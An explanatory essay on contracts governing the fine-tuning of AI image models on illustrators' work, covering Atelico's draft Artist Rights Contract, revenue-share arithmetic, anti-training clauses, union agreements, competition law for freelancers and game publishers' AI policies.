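Contracts for training predate the dispute over image models. In *Template License and Collaboration Agreements for AI Art*, Fjeld (2019) announced a free template from Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic for people who wanted to use existing works as training data. It was meant for AI art projects, whose members often worked together and shared the results. Atelico's draft Artist Rights Contract (ARC), published in 2026, is for a studio and an artist it pays.

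Atelico would benefit from a contract that makes artists comfortable with fine-tuning. Its game depends on models of this kind, and Takahashi (2026), in *Studio Atelico launches AI engine built to run on-device inside games*, reports that it has begun to offer the technology to other developers. Studio Atelico's *Introducing ARC* acknowledges that the studio's lawyer helped write the draft, although the studio has asked artists to criticise it. Pocket Gamer, in *Bobium Brawlers 'pro-artist, AI-powered' creature battler launches into beta*, doubts that players will be easy to persuade. None of this makes the terms bad, and any such contract has to satisfy a studio that wants to train models.

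ARC's main term is **explicit consent** to training. In an earlier essay, *How to use AI in video games without losing your soul*, Studio Atelico's founders promise that artists will sign off on how the studio will use their work, and for which project, before any of it enters a training set. Under this term, a studio can't train on an artist's work if the contract doesn't mention training, whereas an ordinary assignment would let it. The term still needs a standard for "explicit", since a sentence on page nine of a contract could arguably qualify. For digital copies of performers, SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* requires a conspicuous passage that the performer signs or initials separately, with a reasonably specific description of the use.

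Our illustrator should also find out what happens if she refuses the training. If the studio would give the whole job to someone else, her agreement is informed, but she is hardly free to refuse. The studio could address this by offering her two prices for the job, one with training and one without. An outsider can check whether she signed, but would find it much harder to see whether the studio kept to the terms.

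ARC also limits the studio's rights to **one project**, with "no silent reuse across future titles". An ordinary assignment has no such limit, so the studio could keep using a model of her monsters in every game it makes. "Project" needs a careful definition, though, because a paid expansion, a version for another console or an animated series might count as part of the same project or as a new one.

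A contract needs to limit what the model is used for, as well as the project. Molino says in Mobidictum's *What it truly means to be an “AI-First” game studio* that Atelico uses its fine-tuned model only to generate players' creatures, not to make art for its own production. No studio would have hired an artist to paint a monster for each of a million players, but one might well have hired her to paint 50 more for the game itself. If the contract limited only the project, the studio could still use the model to make those 50 instead of hiring her.

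A studio could also get around the project limit by generating 10,000 monsters for the first game, then training a new model on those for the second, without reusing any of the artist's originals. The contract should therefore restrict training on the model's output as it restricts training on her own pictures. She would have trouble detecting either kind of breach. She might notice a familiar look in the next game, but the studio's records would be the only good evidence, and she can't see those unless the contract gives her the right to.

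The model in *Bobium Brawlers* runs on players' phones, so every player receives a copy, and someone with the right skills might extract it. That person would have made no promise to the artist, and the studio couldn't get the copy back.

**Upfront pay** helps an artist only if the contract prices the training separately from the pictures, since freelancers expect a fee for their work anyway. Otherwise she can't tell whether the studio has paid for the training or renamed her usual fee. She can at least check this term herself, by comparing the fee with what she charges other clients.

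The contract adds a share in the project's success, which 80 Level's *Game Studio Petitions for 'Ethical AI in Games' With New Creator Agreement* describes as a "potential" share of revenue when the studio uses an artist's style or assets in AI-generated content. This could be the most valuable term, because an ordinary commission pays nothing after delivery, but it could also be worth nothing. Neither 80 Level's article nor Atelico's announcement gives a percentage or the conditions for payment. If three artists' creatures make up the training set, somebody must also decide whose style a generated creature uses. Splitting the money by the number of pictures each artist supplied would be crude, but all three could check it. To check the revenue, they would need access to the studio's accounts.

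The most unusual term gives artists access to a model trained primarily on their own work. According to 80 Level, they may experiment with it, make more content for the project and use its images in their portfolios. They may not use it to train competing AI systems or for unrelated commercial projects.

Under this clause, our illustrator couldn't use a model of her own style to finish a job for another client more quickly, while the studio could earn money from the same model every day. The restriction is understandable, since the studio paid for the training and doesn't want its game's look turning up elsewhere. She should make sure that it covers only the model and leaves her free to paint similar monsters by hand for anyone. The word "primarily" could also cause trouble. Counted by pictures, no fine-tuned model is trained primarily on one artist, because the base model was trained on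 millions or billions of other pictures. If five artists contribute equally to the fine-tuning, perhaps the model isn't trained primarily on any of them.

An artist who can run the model can see what it has learned from her work and whether it reproduces pictures she never agreed to include. Atelico doesn't advertise this benefit, but access is the only term in ARC that makes some of the others easier to check.

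The draft comes with a statement of intent in which the studio promises to augment human creativity and not replace it, to respect creators' labour and to "seek" ethically sourced base models. These promises describe Atelico's aims, which a future owner may not share, and an artist could hardly sue over any of them.

### What 2% is worth

Suppose the studio that commissioned the cover now wants our illustrator to draw 30 monsters, and plans to fine-tune a model on them so that players can generate their own. It offers her $200 per monster, or $6,000 in total, plus 2% of the game's net revenue. She could ask for a flat training fee instead of the revenue share.

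Traffic NYC's *How to factor in AI usage fees for commercial projects*, written for illustrators' and photographers' agents, suggests adding 20–30% to the usage fee for small brands and 50–100% for advertising and corporate clients in return for two or three years of AI rights. Drug companies and luxury brands might pay $5,000 to $25,000 or more for each artwork. These are agents' asking prices, not a record of what clients have agreed to pay, and an independent studio would probably aim for the bottom of the range. The table applies 50% and 100% to the whole $6,000, which is generous, since a usage fee is often only part of the price of a commission.

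| Net revenue | $6,000 + 2% share | $6,000 + $3,000 flat | $6,000 + $6,000 flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| $3 million | $66,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |

The share beats a flat fee *F* once net revenue passes *F* ÷ 0.02, which is $150,000 for the smaller fee and $300,000 for the larger. Whether that is likely depends on the game. If she puts the chances of the three outcomes at 80%, 15% and 5%, the share is worth

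0.80 × $0 + 0.15 × $6,000 + 0.05 × $60,000 = $3,900

on average. That is more than the smaller flat fee and less than the larger one. But most of it comes from the one chance in 20 of a hit, and four times out of five she would have let the studio train on her work for nothing. An artist who takes on many such commissions can afford to think in averages, and one who takes on two a year probably can't.

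She could ask for $3,000 guaranteed, counted against the 2%. Her total would then be $9,000, $12,000 or $66,000. On the same odds, this costs the studio $2,400 more on average than the share alone, and the studio pays the extra only on games that earn nothing. Small studios will dislike that for good reason, but the share alone puts the same risk on the illustrator, who doesn't decide the budget or the release date.

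Athletics' *How artists should get paid in the age of AI*, written by the head of a design agency, describes a similar choice and recommends letting artists make it. Under "ownership" the client pays a higher fee once, and under "participation" the artist earns more as the client uses the model more, for instance through a royalty on each generated picture. At a royalty of one cent per creature, a million creatures would earn our illustrator $10,000 even if the game lost money. This royalty requires counting the creatures, and Atelico advertises that its engine keeps players' data on their devices, so a game built on it would need some way to report the count without reporting anything else.

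A revenue share depends even more on the meaning of "net". Suppose players spend $600,000 on a game. The store keeps 30%, leaving $420,000. The publisher recovers a $120,000 advance, leaving $300,000, and the studio then deducts its $300,000 in development costs, leaving nothing. Two percent of net revenue could therefore be $8,400, $6,000 or $0, and an accountant could defend any of the three. The illustrator would do better to ask for 1.5% of what the store pays out, which is $6,300 here, than for 2% of what remains after the advance and development costs. She would also need the right to see the store's statements, which the studio can forward at no cost.

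### Clauses that forbid training

Many artists want to refuse training rather than get a better price for it, and several organisations have written contract clauses for them. Variety VIP+ reports that the Concept Art Association, an advocacy group, hired a lawyer to draft standard wording for illustration contracts. The shortest clause, for photographers, comes from the Artist Management Association and fits on an invoice. *A Photo Editor* quotes it as "Deliverables not approved for AI use and/or AI training". A longer version also covers captions, keywords and other metadata, and allows training if the invoice explicitly authorises it.

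Your Visual Colleagues' *What You Can Do* offers a stronger sample clause, in which the client agrees never to use the work "in connection with" AI or machine learning systems, whether to train them or to generate or manipulate pictures. This may be too broad to work well. Photoshop now contains AI tools, as the Artist Management Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning* points out, so a studio that used one to remove a smudge from our illustrator's cover would be in breach. A studio that breaks a clause by accident every week will probably stop paying attention to it, and may argue that nobody meant it literally.

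The *AI Policy* of the illustration agency Jacky Winter is more precise. It forbids clients to train on an artist's work or upload it to AI platforms without agreement, and it expressly covers sketches and roughs. These are easy to overlook, but a studio may hold 20 sketches for every finished picture. The ban on uploads also applies to a studio that never trains a model but uploads an artist's dragon to an image tool and asks for ten more like it. The agency is willing to discuss custom models if the artist is involved and consents, so the ban is in effect an opt-in rule.

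Some agencies have tried to protect style as well. According to ITSme Society's *Preventing an AI Generated Visual Future* (2023), its agencies' clause requires the illustrator's consent before a client uses technologies that can generate works "in the same style or genre". A contract can do this even though copyright doesn't protect style, because the parties can agree to almost any terms. But "genre" goes too far. Any image model can paint fantasy monsters, so read literally, the clause would require a studio that bought one dragon illustration to get the illustrator's consent before using any image model. The clause makes more sense if it covers only tools that the client has trained on the illustrator's work.

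The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, written for American authors, starts from the premise that the publisher has no right to train unless the contract grants it. But it makes an exception, which the Guild advises authors to keep narrow, for "internal AI-powered tools" that a publisher uses in its normal operations, such as marketing. That exception may be harmless in publishing, where such a tool might sort a catalogue or improve a book's search results. In a game studio, the tool could be an image model fine-tuned on the artist's monsters, so an illustrator who copied the clause unchanged might permit the training she meant to forbid.

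The Guild also warns that authors who sell all their rights should write the AI restriction into the contract expressly. The same applies to any artist who assigns a copyright, because she has nothing left to reserve after the transfer and so needs a promise from the studio.

The Guild proposes that authors who are willing to license keep 80–90% of the income from training licences, since the publisher acts mostly as an agent. The Australian Society of Authors recommends clauses to writers and illustrators that are meant to ensure the publisher tells them about a proposed AI licence and gives them time to consider it. These terms cover the sale of a studio's art archive to an AI company, which ARC's revenue share may not cover because the game itself earns nothing from the deal.

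A ban on training is no easier to enforce than a limited permission, but a breach is easier to prove. If the illustrator discovers a model fine-tuned on her monsters, she doesn't have to show that it was used for the wrong project or purpose. A studio with no plans to train also gives up nothing by agreeing to a ban, so a refusal suggests that it may have such plans.

### If the studio is sold or makes a sequel

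If a buyer takes over a whole studio, the studio still owes an illustrator whatever it promised her. If the buyer takes only the game, the artwork and the model, it may acquire them without the promise, because a contract normally binds only the parties who made it. An illustrator who kept her copyright is in a stronger position because she can pursue anyone who copies her work without permission, even if they never signed a contract.

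Some contracts end the seller's responsibility once it has transferred the rights. Law Insider's *Common use of Training data Clause in Contracts* reproduces one such clause, from an American union agreement on audio commercials that forbids producers to train on the work without the union's consent. A safer clause would let the studio transfer the pictures and the model only to a buyer who accepts the artist's terms in writing, and would otherwise require the studio to delete the model. New owners can change a policy on AI quickly, as happened after the sale of ArtStation, though that change favoured artists.

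In a sequel, the studio can usually reuse the 30 monsters if it owns them, just as it can reuse the music. Under ARC's limit, the studio would need a new agreement to generate new monsters with the model, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) generally requires for each new project. The illustrator would have a good bargaining position, because players will expect the sequel to look like the first game. Without the limit, she would have no bargaining power. If the studio would otherwise have ordered 60 new monsters at $200 each, the model saves it $12,000, twice the larger flat fee in the table.

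A studio may not want to depend on an artist who could triple her price or disappear, so the two sides can agree in advance on a fee for a second game. That gives the studio certainty, and the artist knows what she is selling. The proposal from Athletics is similar, with the parties renegotiating after agreed events such as a new campaign. Neither arrangement prevents the studio from hiring other painters to imitate the first game's look and training a model on their pictures.

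### If the artist changes her mind

An artist who sells a drawing can't normally demand it back, and the studio will say that she can't withdraw her permission to train either. But permanent permission is harder to defend if she has delivered a version of her skill that the studio uses for years. Contracts often don't say whether permission can be withdrawn. Terms.Law's *AI and data licensing* describes an archive and a model developer who had agreed on a price in the mid six figures but not on what would happen if a creator withdrew consent. The archive assumed that the developer would retrain the model or adjust it around the missing images. The developer thought it was buying a one-time licence and would never have to remove anything.

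The developer's objection about the cost of retraining is reasonable for a very large base model, but fine-tuning is quick and cheap enough that a studio with ten artists in its training set could leave one out and train again overnight. If the whole set came from one artist, though, there would be nothing left to train on, and a game built around the model would lose its main feature. No sensible studio would invest in such a game if the artist could withdraw consent at any time.

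A workable compromise would let the artist withdraw from future training and future games, while the studio keeps the model in the released game and continues to pay her. She could also have the right to stop all use of the model if the studio doesn't pay her, sells the model to a buyer who rejects her terms, or uses it for something she ruled out, such as a gambling app. Even then, copies on players' phones would remain until the players installed an update.

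### The base model underneath

Fine-tuning contracts cover the artist's pictures but not the base model that the studio fine-tunes. Sam Tung, a storyboard artist who served on the Animation Guild's AI task force, told Variety VIP+ that fine-tuning "doesn't really fix the problem", because the models are always built on something like Stable Diffusion. A studio could get our illustrator's consent for 30 monsters, pay her well, and still use a model trained on other people's work without their consent.

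Atelico says in its essay that it will choose an ethically sourced base model whenever a strong one exists, even if a better-known model performs better, and gives Adobe Firefly over Stable Diffusion as an example. If no ethical model is good enough, it may use what it calls a legacy model until one arrives. Atelico is more candid about this than most studios have been, but it decides for itself what is good enough. The example also doesn't help *Bobium Brawlers*, because Firefly runs on Adobe's servers and the game runs on the player's phone. Firefly has consent problems of its own as well.

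The game's model almost certainly learned from a much larger collection before Luna's drawings gave it a style, although 80 Level's headline describes it as "trained entirely on studio's own artists". Players may ask for a teapot with wings or a haunted cactus, and 100 drawings of creatures can't teach a model what all those words mean. Molino told Mobidictum that the engine supports open-weight foundation models, which are general models that anyone can download, but didn't name the one behind the creatures in either interview.

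The studio also has a legal reason to care about this. Meeka Bondy, a lawyer at the firm Perkins Coie, told Variety VIP+ that the risk of infringement "goes way down" when a studio fine-tunes on work it owns, because the studio's pictures dominate the output. But Bondy added that the output could still closely resemble a work in the base model's training data. The supplier's legal protection may not cover every claim. Adobe promises to defend customers against certain claims over pictures made with other companies' models in its tools, but excludes claims that arise from the customer's own data, including data for fine-tuning.

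A studio with that gap may try to pass the risk on to the artist. Freelance contracts commonly require artists to guarantee that their work doesn't infringe anyone's rights and to pay the costs if it does. Our illustrator can reasonably give that guarantee for her 30 monsters, but she shouldn't extend it to the output of a model trained on them, since she didn't choose the base model and doesn't know what data went into it.

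The artist can ask the studio to name the base model in the contract and to tell her before changing it. She could then look up the developer's public summary of the model's training data, if there is one, and decide whether she wants her name on the result. If the model was trained on pictures from the open web, it may have learned from her own portfolio. The studio would then be paying her for 30 pictures and using up to 200 more without payment.

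## Bargaining power: unions, freelancers and independent studios

An illustrator can find a good clause against AI training in a few minutes, but a studio has to sign it. Whether the studio signs depends mostly on what each side would do if the talks failed, which economists call its outside option. A party that would lose little by walking away has the stronger position if the other would lose a lot.

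Suppose a studio wants 30 monsters painted and values the right to train on them at $3,000. One painter would do the job for $6,000 and allow training. The studio will then pay at most $3,000 to an illustrator of about the same skill who refuses training, because at any higher price the painter is the better deal. If the illustrator could earn $4,000 elsewhere in the same weeks, she and the studio can't agree on a price, and the painter gets the job.

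If every painter refused to allow training, the studio would pay her up to $6,000 and she would lose no money by refusing, which is a reason for painters to bargain as a group. But the studio might also generate the monsters with an image model, and as these models improve, that option limits what any group of artists can ask for.

### The strong position that an EU opinion assumed

Szpunar wrote in his opinion in the Like Company case that his reading of the law would leave news publishers "in a strong bargaining position" towards chatbot companies, because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that Szpunar never compares what the two sides would do without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google risks its search traffic, while Google can base its answer on somebody else's article.

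Schrepel adds that no competition authority has found the bargaining strength that Szpunar attributes to publishers. The French, German, Spanish, British and EU authorities have all examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and Szpunar's opinion cites none of them. The French authority ordered Google in 2020 to negotiate with publishers in good faith and fined it €500 million a year later for failing to do so, which suggests that the publishers could not protect their interests on their own.

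Schrepel writes about press publishers and chatbots that look up current articles, not directly about training image models, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to illustrators. A chatbot can't answer a question about yesterday's election without somebody's report of it, whereas any base model can be trained without our illustrator's dragon. She has more bargaining power with a studio that wants to fine-tune a model on her particular style, although the studio could pay an imitator instead.

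### Employees: the Animation Guild's 2024 contract

American law lets employed artists refuse work together until their employer agrees to terms for everyone, which the painters in the example couldn't do. The closest test so far comes from Hollywood animation, where staff draw storyboards and character designs much like a game studio's concept art. Their union, the Animation Guild, is a branch of IATSE, which represents film and television crews. The Guild bargains with an alliance of the big studios.

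The Animation Guild and the AMPTP, which represents the studios, reached a tentative deal in November 2024. *Animation Guild and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement* lists "notification and consultation provisions" on AI among the gains, along with wage rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over three years. Producers must meet with artists who have concerns about an AI system, according to Variety VIP+. The guild also proposed limits on training AI with the drawings its members make at work, but didn't get them. Members also can't refuse to use generative AI, a right Hollywood's writers won in 2023.

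The contract therefore lets artists learn some of what a studio is doing and argue their case, but the studio still decides. The storyboard artist Sam Tung, who sat on the guild's negotiating committee, told Variety VIP+ that members feared that drawing designs that would improve a studio's model was "effectively digging your own grave."

Animation Magazine (2024) reported that three other members of the committee said publicly they would vote against the deal because its AI terms were too weak. Members nevertheless ratified it with 76.1% in favour, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*. The deal also covered pay and health benefits, so the result shows that members preferred the whole package to reopening the talks, possibly with a strike, but not that three quarters of them accepted training. Many had poor alternatives, since artists had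 told Variety VIP+ of layoffs and falling pay that year. The guild's business representative, Steve Kaplan, said afterwards that members wanted more done about generative AI and that the guild would lobby for legislation.

The contract runs until 2027, and the unions have spent much of 2026 preparing for the next round:

- DreamWorks' remote workers ratified their first contract with the guild, as Lang (2026) reports in *DreamWorks Remote Workers Ratify First TAG Contract*, and production managers at Sony Pictures Animation voted to unionise.
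- Visual effects workers at Apple Studios won a first IATSE contract that includes protections on AI, according to Lang (2026), in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*.
- IATSE hired its first labour and technology officer, the video engineer Jillian Arnold, who will take part in contract negotiations, Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE’s First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026) reports.
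- On 4 December IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study how AI affects entertainment workers.

More members and better information should strengthen the guild in 2027, but neither changes what studios may do with drawings made before then.

Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks, has urged artists to negotiate consent, credit and pay, as Lang (2026) describes in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*. Two years earlier, the guild had tried to negotiate over training while representing a whole workforce. Artists who negotiate alone will probably find it harder.

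### What game performers won by striking

Voice and motion-capture performers in games have done better. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck against major game companies from July 2024 until June 2025, and members ratified a new agreement the next month with about 95% in favour. A company now needs a performer's consent to make a digital replica, an artificial copy of their voice or movements, and must disclose how it intends to use the replica. Performers can also suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

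That last right matters a great deal for bargaining, because without it a company could wait out a strike by generating new lines in the strikers' voices. Hollywood's animators have no equivalent right. If they strike in 2027, a studio with a model fine-tuned on their drawings could keep producing images in their style.

Performers had some advantages that illustrators lack. Players recognise a voice and expect to hear it again in the sequel. Several American states also give people rights over their own voices, whereas no one owns a drawing style. The consent rules concern replicas of identifiable people, so they are not a model for a general limit on training.

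One rule from television animation would transfer more easily. SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024) says that a producer who puts performers' names into a prompt to generate a voice needs their consent. A similar clause for illustrators would stop a studio from typing Greg Rutkowski's name into an image tool without his consent. This would be a small concession for studios, but it would do little to prevent fine-tuning, which requires an artist's files rather than their name. SAG-AFTRA members ratified another television animation deal in October 2026 (Ray 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*), and *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang 2026) describes its AI protections as expanded.

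Two current union campaigns seek different kinds of control, one over the use of AI tools and the other over training. CWA (2026), a union that represents workers at Microsoft's Xbox studios, wants contract language that respects their role in judging where generative AI is appropriate. That language would not necessarily stop a studio from training on an artist's drawings. The American Federation of Musicians, which has more than 80,000 members, is asking record labels for the right to approve or refuse training on members' music, along with credit and payment. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) says talks were due to restart in November. If the musicians succeed, the animators will have a precedent in 2027.

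### The European game unions' manifesto

European game workers have published demands but have not yet won a contract. On 16 November 2026, the day their unions met in Manchester, they published a manifesto against generative AI. IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry* (2026) names British, Irish and Spanish unions and an Italian works council as its authors. Parker (2026), in *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers*, adds the French STJV and the German GDRT. The unions first met in Paris a year earlier, and STJV's *One industry, one fight* (2025) already called for careers "free from the imposition of automated content creation".

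The unions' best argument in the manifesto is that generative AI would empower workers, as its supporters claim, only if workers could choose whether to use it. Some employers order them to use it. Others leave the choice open but set deadlines that nobody can meet without it, which the unions don't consider a real choice.

The manifesto also says, without giving figures, that some workers have had to train the models that replaced them and that generative AI is causing a marked decline in junior jobs. Games companies have cut many jobs since 2023 for other reasons too, such as overexpansion during the pandemic, so the decline in junior jobs would be hard to attribute to AI alone.

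According to Matsumoto's Japanese report (2026), the manifesto recommends that workers avoid generative AI where they can, that employers not force it on them, and that players support games made without it. Parker quotes the principle behind this, that workers should decide "when, where and how" to use the technology, and adds that the unions want players to say publicly that they dislike it. Gulczyński (2026), in *Europejskie związki zawodowe opublikowały manifest przeciw AI*, reports the manifesto's warning that if studios come to depend on these tools, the tools' owners will set the price. Kerr (2026), in *GenAI does not create, it appropriates*, presents the manifesto as a demand for regulation.

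The unions' guidance is broader than Steam's disclosure rule because it covers concept art and reference pictures that players never see. However, its advice to workers is mostly about using AI. The unions object to developers training models on other people's work without permission or payment, but an employer that owns a staff artist's drawings can still fine-tune a model on them, even if she follows the advice and never uses an image tool.

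*AI for Creative Workers* (2025), a manifesto from the TUC, Britain's federation of unions, comes closer to addressing that problem. It proposes making commercial training opt-in and creating a right to have work removed from training datasets. It also argues that workers can't give informed consent unless they know whether their work may be used to train a model. Like the game unions' manifesto, it doesn't bind employers unless a union negotiates its terms into an agreement or Parliament enacts them.

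### Freelancers and American competition law

If a studio's employed artists agree to refuse the use of their work for training image models, American law treats this as collective bargaining, but the same agreement among 50 freelance illustrators may be an illegal cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and each freelancer counts as a separate business under it. Congress later exempted workers who organise, but courts have mostly applied the exemption to employees.

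In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers in private practice who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Court treated their boycott as price-fixing. Voice actors also work for many companies, often for a day at a time, but they could strike because they work as employees under union contracts.

The line isn't completely fixed. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston sided with jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race for the fees on offer, holding that independent contractors can benefit from the antitrust exemption when the dispute is about pay for their labour. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling. On its reasoning, our illustrator's commissions look like labour and her art pack looks like goods, so a group of illustrators might be allowed to bargain with studios over commissions but not with the store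 over art packs.

Illustrators are usually advised to keep the copyright in their work, but owning it makes them look more like businesses and less like workers, which can make it harder to bargain collectively. American playwrights, who normally keep the copyright in their plays, have long struggled to bargain as a group for this reason.

Freelancers may still lobby for legislation together, and an association can publish sample clauses, as the Concept Art Association does, provided that each artist decides alone whether to insist on them. They can't safely agree that none of them will sign without the clause. In the example of the 30 monsters, only that agreement would have raised our illustrator's price. Collective licensing doesn't solve this problem, because it covers existing pictures, not the terms of new commissions.

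### What the EU's 2022 guidelines allow

EU competition law also treats self-employed people as businesses. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2014 in a case about substitute musicians in Dutch orchestras, but said that people self-employed only in name count as workers. The European Commission's guidelines of September 2022 are more generous, covering people who work without employees and rely mainly on their own labour, which describes most freelance illustrators.

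Freelancers may bargain together if their situation is comparable to that of employees. They may qualify if they earn at least half of their work income from a single client, work side by side with the client's employees, or work through a digital labour platform. Even if they do not qualify, the European Commission says it will not act against collective agreements with a client that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. It takes the same approach to agreements that authors make under national laws on fair pay for creators.

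Suppose our illustrator lives in the EU and earns €40,000 a year.

| Whom she wants to bargain with, alongside other illustrators | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A studio of four with €600,000 turnover that pays her €6,000 (15%) | Not covered by the income or size tests |
| The same studio, if it pays her €22,000 (55%) | Allowed, because she depends on it |
| A studio of 80 that pays her €6,000 | The Commission won't intervene |
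| The store that sells her art pack | Doubtful, since she is selling a finished product |

The size rule makes sense because a group of 200 illustrators could easily overpower a studio of four, but it means freelancers who work mostly for small independent studios get the least help.

The guidelines also don't bind national courts, because they only state what the Commission won't act against, and they don't require any studio to negotiate. A European association of game illustrators could lawfully ask a large publisher to include a ban on AI training in every contract. The publisher could lawfully ignore the request, though it might reconsider if enough illustrators turned down its work.

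### Publishers that ban AI

An independent studio often has more bargaining power than the artist it commissions for a cover, but less than the publisher it signs with. Some publishers use their stronger position to oppose generative AI. Tim Bender, who runs the strategy game publisher Hooded Horse, told Kotaku that his company's contracts now forbid AI assets. Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) criticises the policy.

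The title overstates what Bender described. The contract prohibits AI assets, and the publisher separately recommends that developers avoid generative AI everywhere else. Bender's reason is that a studio may generate a placeholder picture and forget to replace it before release.

Techdirt infers that the real concern is quality control, and argues that Hooded Horse should check finished games instead of banning a technology that might have good uses. Bender calls it an ethical question. Both could be right, since someone who thinks generated art is wrong also needs a way to keep it out. Techdirt's criticism is fair against a ban on all AI use but much weaker against the narrower contract term, because a small publisher can easily ask for a promise but would struggle to inspect thousands of pictures for traces of an image model.

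Such a ban protects our illustrator without her having to ask for anything. A studio that can't ship generated monsters has little reason to fine-tune a model on hers for that game. But the promise is between the studio and the publisher, so she couldn't enforce it, and the publisher could waive it at any time. It also wouldn't stop the studio from training on her monsters for another game with another publisher.

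### Warranties and the small studio

Publishers that allow AI often leave the legal risk with the studio. Their contracts usually require the studio to warrant that the game infringes nobody's rights and to indemnify the publisher for its costs if it does, the same guarantee that studios ask of freelancers. Studios could promise this fairly confidently when their own people had painted everything.

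Suppose a generated monster resembles a picture in the base model's training data, and the resulting claim costs the publisher $80,000, which the studio has promised to pay. The studio used an image tool at $40 a month, and the supplier's standard terms limit compensation to the past year's fees, or $480. The studio must pay the other $79,520 itself, although the supplier chose the training data and the studio never saw it.

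Aetheric Games, quoted in Grayson's (2026) *All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI*, treats all generated content as unethical because, it says, users can't verify that a model's training material was collected legally. That goes too far for a model trained on well-documented licensed data. But users can't verify this for most models, and a studio that can't check the data can't honestly give an unlimited warranty about the output.

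Ownership is uncertain too. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *AI and games* that where British law treats a picture as computer-generated, the author might be the person who wrote the prompt or the AI provider, and that this is untested. It advises studios to settle ownership in their contract with the provider. Otherwise, a studio may be promising its publisher rights it doesn't have.

A fairer warranty would cover what the studio controls, such as the work of its staff and freelancers. The studio would list the AI tools it used, and a publisher that approved the list would share the risk of using those tools. A studio with several offers might get these terms, but one that needs the advance to pay next month's wages probably won't.

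### Depending on other companies' tools

The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) represents more than 2,500 studios, mostly small and medium-sized, through national associations. It said in 2023 that only the giants of the industry can build their own generative tools entirely in-house (EGDF 2023). Smaller studios depend on outside suppliers, so they need safeguards such as running the tool on their own servers and a contractual promise that the supplier won't train on what they upload.

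Standard terms often offer neither. EGDF contrasted OpenAI's terms, which let users opt out of training, with Midjourney's, which gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to users' prompts and pictures. It asked the EU to protect creators from "unfair forced licensing" imposed through contracts they can't negotiate. If our illustrator's client uploaded her cover under terms like Midjourney's, it might grant the supplier rights she never gave the studio.

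Freelancers could make EGDF's complaint about studios too, since many receive a standard contract that they must either sign or turn down. But the federation emphasises freedom of contract between studios and artists. It points out that game artists are often employees with good salaries and bonuses, and it wants them to be able to permit training on terms they find acceptable. It also opposes compulsory collective licensing and considers the existing opt-outs sufficient. That is a natural position for an association of studios, but its argument for protecting the weaker party also applies when that party is a freelancer.

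### Refusal as a selling point

A studio with little power over publishers and suppliers can still appeal to players by making artists' consent a selling point. Polygon Treehouse, the British studio behind *Röki*, worked with other independent developers to design a free "No Gen AI" badge for store pages. *The No Gen AI Seal* gives training without permission or payment as the reason for the badge, and says it lets players support developers whose ethics they share.

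Nobody has published a measurement of the badge's effect on sales, and Polygon Treehouse hasn't tracked how many studios use it. If hand-made art costs a studio $30,000 more than generated art, and the studio keeps $14 of each $20 sale, the badge would have to attract about 2,143 extra buyers for the studio to break even. At a price of $10, it would have to attract twice as many.

Nobody checks the badge, either, so a dishonest studio can use it. Honest studios also face false accusations. Abandoned Sheep told Grayson that people accused it of using AI for promotional art that an artist had made by hand in 2022, then made the same accusation against that artist's replacement. Sketches and layered files would settle such a dispute, but they are also excellent material for fine-tuning. Our illustrator could agree to show them to the studio on request and keep the files herself.

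### Independent developers who use AI

Other independent developers have decided that they can't afford to refuse generative AI, or don't want to. *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure* (2026), from Edge magazine's newsletter Knowledge, describes several. *Slotbound*, which one developer made with generative AI tools, grossed more than $1 million in its first week on Steam. One hit is weak evidence about the average game, since Steam receives thousands that hardly anyone buys. But enough players will pay for such a game to make one developer a good living, so artists can't count on customers to enforce their consent.

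An unnamed developer told Knowledge that AI had been as transformative for coding as freely available game engines, and that work that once meant persuading engineers and waiting for weeks now takes an afternoon. The newsletter calls the unions' claim that work with generative AI is less fulfilling "debatable" for developers with fewer resources. The unions write mainly about employees whose bosses impose the tools, while solo developers choose their own. But that freedom doesn't settle whether the people whose work was used to train the tools had any choice.

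The strictest refusals may also discourage studios from disclosing AI use. House House, the studio behind *Big Walk*, drew heavy criticism after disclosing that AI had assisted with under 0.1% of the game's code. Nineteen jurors of the Independent Games Festival then pledged not to vote for any game that used generative AI in any capacity, including code. The pledge isn't festival policy. Osama Dorias, one of the signatories, told Knowledge that it was unfair to single out House House when other studios had disclosed AI use to the festival but not on Steam. A studio that saw this reaction might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose. That would hurt illustrators, who depend on studios' openness to find out what happened to their work.

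*The Roottrees Are Dead* falls between the two camps. Its original version used Midjourney images. For the commercial remaster on Steam, the developers replaced them with human-made art but used the generated images as a reference. Robin Ward, who co-developed the remaster, accepts that it would still count as an AI game under a strict rule.

A studio might offer our illustrator a similar job, repainting 30 generated monsters for $6,000. She would have to turn it down under a strict boycott, but could accept it under a rule that applied only to the finished game. Neither policy would help her find out whether the base model had been trained on her portfolio.
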